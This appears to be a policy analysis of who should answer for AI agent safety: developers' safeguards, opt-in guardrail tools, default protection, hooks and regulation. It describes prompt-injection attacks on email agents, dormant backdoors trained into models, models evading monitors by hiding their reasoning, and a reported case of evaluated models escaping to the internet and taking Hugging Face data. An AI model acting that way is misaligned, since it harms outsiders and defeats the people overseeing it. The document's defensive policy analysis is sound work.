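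A buyer cannot read *t* off a tool's test score, because the tool and the developer's safeguards may have the same blind spots. Take 1,000 harmful actions, of which developer safeguards stop 900. Each of these three tools stops 800 of the 1,000 when tested alone:

| Tool | Stops, of the 900 that the developer also stops | Stops, of the 100 that the developer misses | Score alone | Miss rate with both layers |
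|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 80 | 80% | 2% |
| B | 750 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| C | 800 | 0 | 80% | 10% |

Tool C has the same score as Tool A but adds nothing because it overlaps with the developer's safeguards. Such overlap is likely when a tool's maker trains it on the same public attacks the developer used, or when its judge is closely related to the agent's own model. Both layers may also lack the same information, such as which database holds live records. If 30% of users adopt a tool that catches 27% of what the developer's safeguards miss, as RAIL Guard's check on tool calls did, the average miss rate across all users would fall only from 10% to 9.2%.

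A check that works differently from the model, such as the airline searching its booking records, is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

### If developers relax

The model so far assumes that developers keep their safeguards unchanged. If developers let their miss rate rise because many customers have outside tools, the benefit of those tools can disappear. The next table uses the tool that catches 80% of what the developer misses.

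| Users with the tool | Average miss rate if developers change nothing | Developer miss rate at which the average is back to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| 60% | 5.2% | 19.2% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 50.0% |

With 30% adoption, total harm exceeds its old level once the developer's miss rate passes about 13.2%. At that point, people with the tool are still much better off than before, with 2.6% of harmful actions succeeding, while people without it face nearly a third more harm. If developers dropped their safeguards, 76% of harmful actions would succeed overall. Even that figure assumes the tool would still stop 80% of harmful actions, including those the model used to refuse.

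A developer could become less careful about safeguards without deciding to. A team with a deadline might leave an expensive safeguard for the next version because its largest customers already run gateways. The law may do little to discourage this, since Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

There is no good direct evidence on whether agent makers relax their own safeguards when outside tools are available, but the indirect evidence suggests they don't. Microsoft built antivirus into Windows, and Anthropic and Cursor made automated reviewers the default, even though outside products were already on sale. Google monitors its internal agents in addition to training the model to behave well, and *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) still calls that training the primary defence.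 But the monitoring is Google's own, so it shows little about how a developer responds to other companies' tools. Adoption of outside tools may also still be too low for developers to be tempted to rely on them.

Testers could check whether a developer has relaxed its own safeguards. AMTSO's draft already has them run each attack with the outside product switched off, which also measures how often the developer's safeguards miss an attack. If a laboratory published that miss rate for every new version of an agent, using new attacks of similar difficulty, a developer would have trouble hiding weaker safeguards.

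### Six kinds of harm

An average also hides large differences between harms. For some, adoption could reach 90% and the tool would still not be running where it was needed.

| Harm | Who can see it | Who wants it stopped | Does opt-in protection reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletion | A tool in the harness or operating system; the user, afterwards | The user, the employer and the developer | Yes, for people who install it |
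| Leaked secrets | A tool that checks outgoing data | The secret's owner, who may not be the user | Partly, and best for the user's own secrets |
| Prompt injection | A tool that checks what the agent reads and does; the developer, across many customers | Everyone but the attacker | Partly, and people without a tool remain targets |
| Deliberate misuse by the user | The company that hosts the model; the victim's own defences | Victims, the authorities and usually the developer | No, because the user can decline it |
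| Harm to outsiders | Often only the outsiders | The outsiders | Only where it also protects the user |
| A model pursuing aims of its own | The developer, in part; a tool, once the model acts | Almost everyone | Partly, for visible actions on protected machines |

Accidents are the strongest argument for opt-in tools, and they seem to be common. Google's monitoring prototype has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the events it flagged came from an agent misreading its instructions or being too eager to finish the job, not from hostile intent. But counting events doesn't measure their severity, and one theft of a customer database could do more harm than many deleted folders.

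How well an outside tool can protect against an attack depends largely on the attacker's access. Kim and colleagues distinguish external attackers, who can only plant material for the agent to find, from user-level attackers, who can feed text to the agent directly, and internal attackers, who can tamper with its model or memory. A user-side tool suits the external case because the user and the toolmaker both want the attack to fail. A user-level attacker, however, may be the person who controls the tool. An internal attacker can train a hidden behaviour into the model that stays dormant until triggered, and an outside tool would have no chance to detect it until the agent acted.

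AI models can harm outsiders even when no user is involved. According to the blog post *untrusted model output*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal evaluation had reached the open internet and taken data from the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No customer had set the models a task, so no safety tool on a customer's computer could have stopped them, and the only safeguards were OpenAI's controls and Hugging Face's own defences.

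*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines the case in the last row of the table. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. This definition excludes prompt injection, but a tool that has access only to the forbidden command might be unable to distinguish the two.

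Outside tools may also get worse at catching this kind of harm as models improve. Google's monitors currently read the model's written reasoning. Shah and Flynn expect this to become insufficient once models can detect monitoring or reason without writing anything down. Monitors would then have to analyse the model's behaviour and perhaps inspect its inner workings. Outside toolmakers cannot inspect the inner workings of a closed model, so they could only analyse its behaviour.

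### The case for defending outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument against relying on the model for safety. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it, and that the model often has no information about that use. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain nothing worse than a request to open a link before a deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which someone asking a model to write the email doesn't have to show it. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any persuasive email, including ordinary marketing.

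They conclude from this that defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Otherwise, safeguards inside the model will miss real misuse and refuse innocent requests. They also want third parties to lead the search for dangerous uses, because developers would be more comfortable not knowing about misuse they cannot prevent.

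Their argument has limits, most of which they state themselves. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They accept that models should refuse some requests whatever the context, such as those for sexual images of children. The argument also predates the agents of 2026. When one agent builds the fake login page, gathers the addresses and sends the emails, its developer's safeguards have far more evidence of the scheme than they would if a model wrote only one email. This weakens the argument when applied to agents but doesn't refute it, because attackers can still divide the work so that no single session reveals the purpose.

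Defences "outside the model" include much more than outside tools. An email scanner protects the victim without needing the attacker's cooperation. The permission system in a harness and monitoring by the company that hosts the model are also outside the model, but both are developer safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such monitoring much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each alone. Their argument is about misuse, and a program that the user chooses to install is the one outside defence that does nothing against a user who intends harm.

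The argument for outside controls is stronger for prompt injection, and leading developers accept a version of it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for those developers, advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends fixed limits on an agent's functions and permitted actions, set outside the model's reasoning so that they still apply if planted text manipulates the model.

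One such limit concerns what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An email agent commonly has all three, so a stranger's message can contain hidden instructions to collect private emails and forward them. If the agent can read mail only from trusted senders, or send only to approved addresses, that attack fails even if the model would follow the instructions. An employer can impose either restriction with an outside tool, without changing the model, but the agent then cannot answer a new customer.

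Other limits have to be built in by the harness's developer. A design called CaMeL, for example, turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language, and the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. Text from a stranger's email then cannot silently become a command. Developers have to build the agent around this design, so a customer could not easily add it to a finished product.

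### The case for giving developers the main duty

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The layered model supports a stronger claim. If a tool catches 80% of the failures a developer misses and 30% of users adopt it, the developer could match its effect just by reducing its own miss rate from 10% to 7.6%. That improvement would reach every user of the agent, including those who have never heard of safety tools or would refuse to install one.

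A better model also helps, even without an outside check. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 more than halved the share of runs that broke a rule. The tests were not designed to separate the effects of safety training from those of general ability, so part of the improvement probably came from GPT-5 being more capable overall.

Those who favour outside defences can point to the same result. An airline still cannot put an agent in charge of refunds if it breaks a rule in a fifth of test runs. Hong and colleagues say that when an agent acts for a company, what matters is whether certain actions can be ruled out, even when someone is trying to cause them. Exact checks can rule out an action in a way that training cannot. The last few percentage points of rule-breaking may also be the hardest for a developer to remove without making the model refuse legitimate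 work.

Supporters of a developer duty can answer that nobody can write such checks for everything a coding agent might do on a laptop, so the user still relies on the model's judgement for actions the checks don't cover.

The sharpest disagreement is over models that pursue their own aims. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, which is a good reason to hold the developer responsible. But a developer may be mistaken about its own model, or slow to admit a problem. A rule that blocks an agent from deleting backups works regardless of why the agent tries to delete them, and a monitor run by someone else doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Google's plan similarly treats its own agents as possible insider threats, in case their training has not worked.

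The evidence favours making developers mainly responsible for the protections everyone needs, because nothing else reaches people who don't choose any safety tools. But developers can't do the whole job through training, which cannot supply facts that only the customer knows. Narayanan and Kapoor, who put most defences outside the model, still argue that developers who profit from good uses of AI should morally bear some of the social cost of harmful ones.

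### How official guidance divides the work

Governments and industry bodies published four documents in 2026 that try to divide this work. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, followed in May. The Frontier Model Forum's brief came out in June and the US agencies' practices in October. All four are non-binding advice.

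| Guidance | Developers | Deployers and operators | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Suppliers whose obligations the deployer should settle by contract | Remain accountable for what their agents do | Follow the rules, attend training, report problems |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Secure design and development | Secure deployment and operation, shared with vendors | Not a named audience |
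| Frontier Model Forum | Anticipate likely uses, defend against prompt injection | Isolate agents, limit access, monitor, keep logs | Decide what the agent is for and what it may touch |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Prepare for, detect, contain and report incidents in training and evaluation | May need the same practices | Not a named audience |

IMDA places the most responsibility on the deployer. A company that buys an agent should check whether it comes with access keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent and a record of tool calls. If these are missing, the company should look for another product, build its own or give the agent a narrower job, such as one without access to sensitive data. A bank can follow this advice, but the storage firm has little power to negotiate and probably accepted its supplier's standard terms. It may also have nobody who could build an alternative,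 so narrowing the agent's job is its only realistic option.

The Australian-led guidance has chapters on deployment and operation that are mainly for vendors and operators, but it also says developers "may want to reference" them to make sure that customers can apply the recommended measures to their agents. Those measures include limits that an agent cannot override, overlapping layers of protection and a second agent that compares new tasks with policy. A customer cannot add any of these to an agent that offers no way to attach them, so the guidance comes close to asking developers to provide hooks, though in very soft language.

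The Frontier Model Forum describes the harness as a natural point for monitoring, logging and enforcement, since an agent's actions pass through it. Yet its list of responsibilities defines tool and harness providers without giving them any tasks. Neither that list nor IMDA's chain of suppliers has a separate category for makers of safety tools. A company that reads either document would learn what to expect from its model developer but not what to demand from its guardrail vendor, such as a statement of which actions the guardrail can check.

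The US agencies address cases where an agent escapes its limits before anyone has bought it, when customers' tools cannot help. Three of their ten practices apply after an escape: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hugging Face would have been one of those affected parties in July.

### Protection by default

If opt-in leaves most people uncovered, the simplest remedy is to turn protection on by default. In the layered model, raising use of the tool from 30% to 90% lowers the average miss rate from 7.6% to 2.8%, even if the tool itself doesn't improve. Agent makers have already done this with their own reviewers, and a computer maker or employer could do it with an outside tool.

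Default safety tools have two drawbacks. If most agents used the same one, its blind spots and faulty updates would affect all of them, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. Agent makers would also tend to choose their own tools as defaults. An owner could reduce both problems by letting users pick from several tools that have passed an independent test, while making sure that one is always running.

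The right default setting may also depend on where the agent is used. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. That is sound for a power company's control system, but on a programmer's laptop it could mean dozens of prompts a day, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may give only an illusion of oversight. A default that blocks a short list of disastrous actions and only records the rest would offer less protection in theory, but users might leave it on for longer.

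### Guaranteed hooks

Laws or large contracts could require agent makers to let outside software inspect and stop an action before it happens. They should also require makers to give those tools the same information that the makers' own permission systems have.

The harness must run the safety check itself. Some safety services give the agent a function and an instruction to call it before doing anything risky. A model that forgets the instruction or is misled by planted text will skip the call. NVIDIA says that a control the agent can decline to invoke is not an effective security control.

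Hooks would make good tools possible but wouldn't make anyone use them, so by themselves they leave *a* unchanged. They also have gaps. Toyoda and colleagues point out that a background process can keep running after the call that started it has ended, and the harness doesn't check its later operations. A right to hooks still seems worth having. It would place little burden on agent makers, since several competing products already offer hooks, and it would stop a maker from withdrawing them once it started selling its own guardrail.

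### Purchasing rules

Large buyers can get developers to change their agents without a new law. A health service or government department could refuse to buy any agent that lacks hooks, logs of tool calls or separate credentials for each agent. Once a developer has built these features for one large customer, it has little reason to withhold them from others, so small firms may get features they could not have negotiated themselves. The Australian-led guidance supports this approach by suggesting that operators consult its chapters on design and development when choosing an agent.

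The effect is weaker outside the workplace, because nobody negotiates on behalf of a person who downloads an agent to sort family photographs. Purchasing rules can also become form-filling unless the buyer asks for a coverage measurement and a recent independent test.

### Compulsory controls for risky uses

Governments could go further and require certain controls where an agent can do serious damage. Suppose that risky uses account for 60% of all harm, that the law requires a tool for those uses, and that adoption elsewhere stays at 30%. With the tool that catches 80% of what developer safeguards miss, the average miss rate falls to about 4.2%. The inputs are again illustrative, but they show why a rule limited to risky uses can achieve much of what universal coverage would.

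The law would have to say which uses are risky. IMDA's framework offers a workable starting point, because it grades an agent's job by features that an inspector could check:

- whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems
- whether it can change records or only read them
- whether someone could undo what it does
- how much it decides for itself

By this measure, the same agent could be exempt when it summarises meetings and covered when it makes payments, whereas a rule based on model size would treat both jobs alike.

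The law should also describe what a control must achieve without specifying which product to use. Each requirement should be precise enough for code to enforce and a court to judge, such as "no payment above a set amount without a person's approval" rather than "nothing unsafe." The field has had little practice at writing such precise requirements. Of the 80 agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no safety or security requirements and another 24% gave only general goals. A regulator that wanted to start soon would do best with banking, travel or medical records, where companies already have exact rules for their human staff.

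Industry will resist mandatory rules. In January NIST (2026), the US standards agency, asked for public comments on agent security. Trade associations urged it to keep any guidance voluntary, risk-based and free of detailed prescriptions, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Most of these groups represent companies that would have to pay for the controls. One of them, the App Association, warned that rules written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small developers, a point that deserves more weight. A requirement that developers can meet with a free tool or a simple check in code would address much of that objection.

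Rules for deployers still would not restrain a fraudster who runs an agent at home. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring the company that hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. But a fraudster with a capable open-weight model and enough hardware needs no host, and protection then depends on the victims' email filters and their banks' fraud checks.
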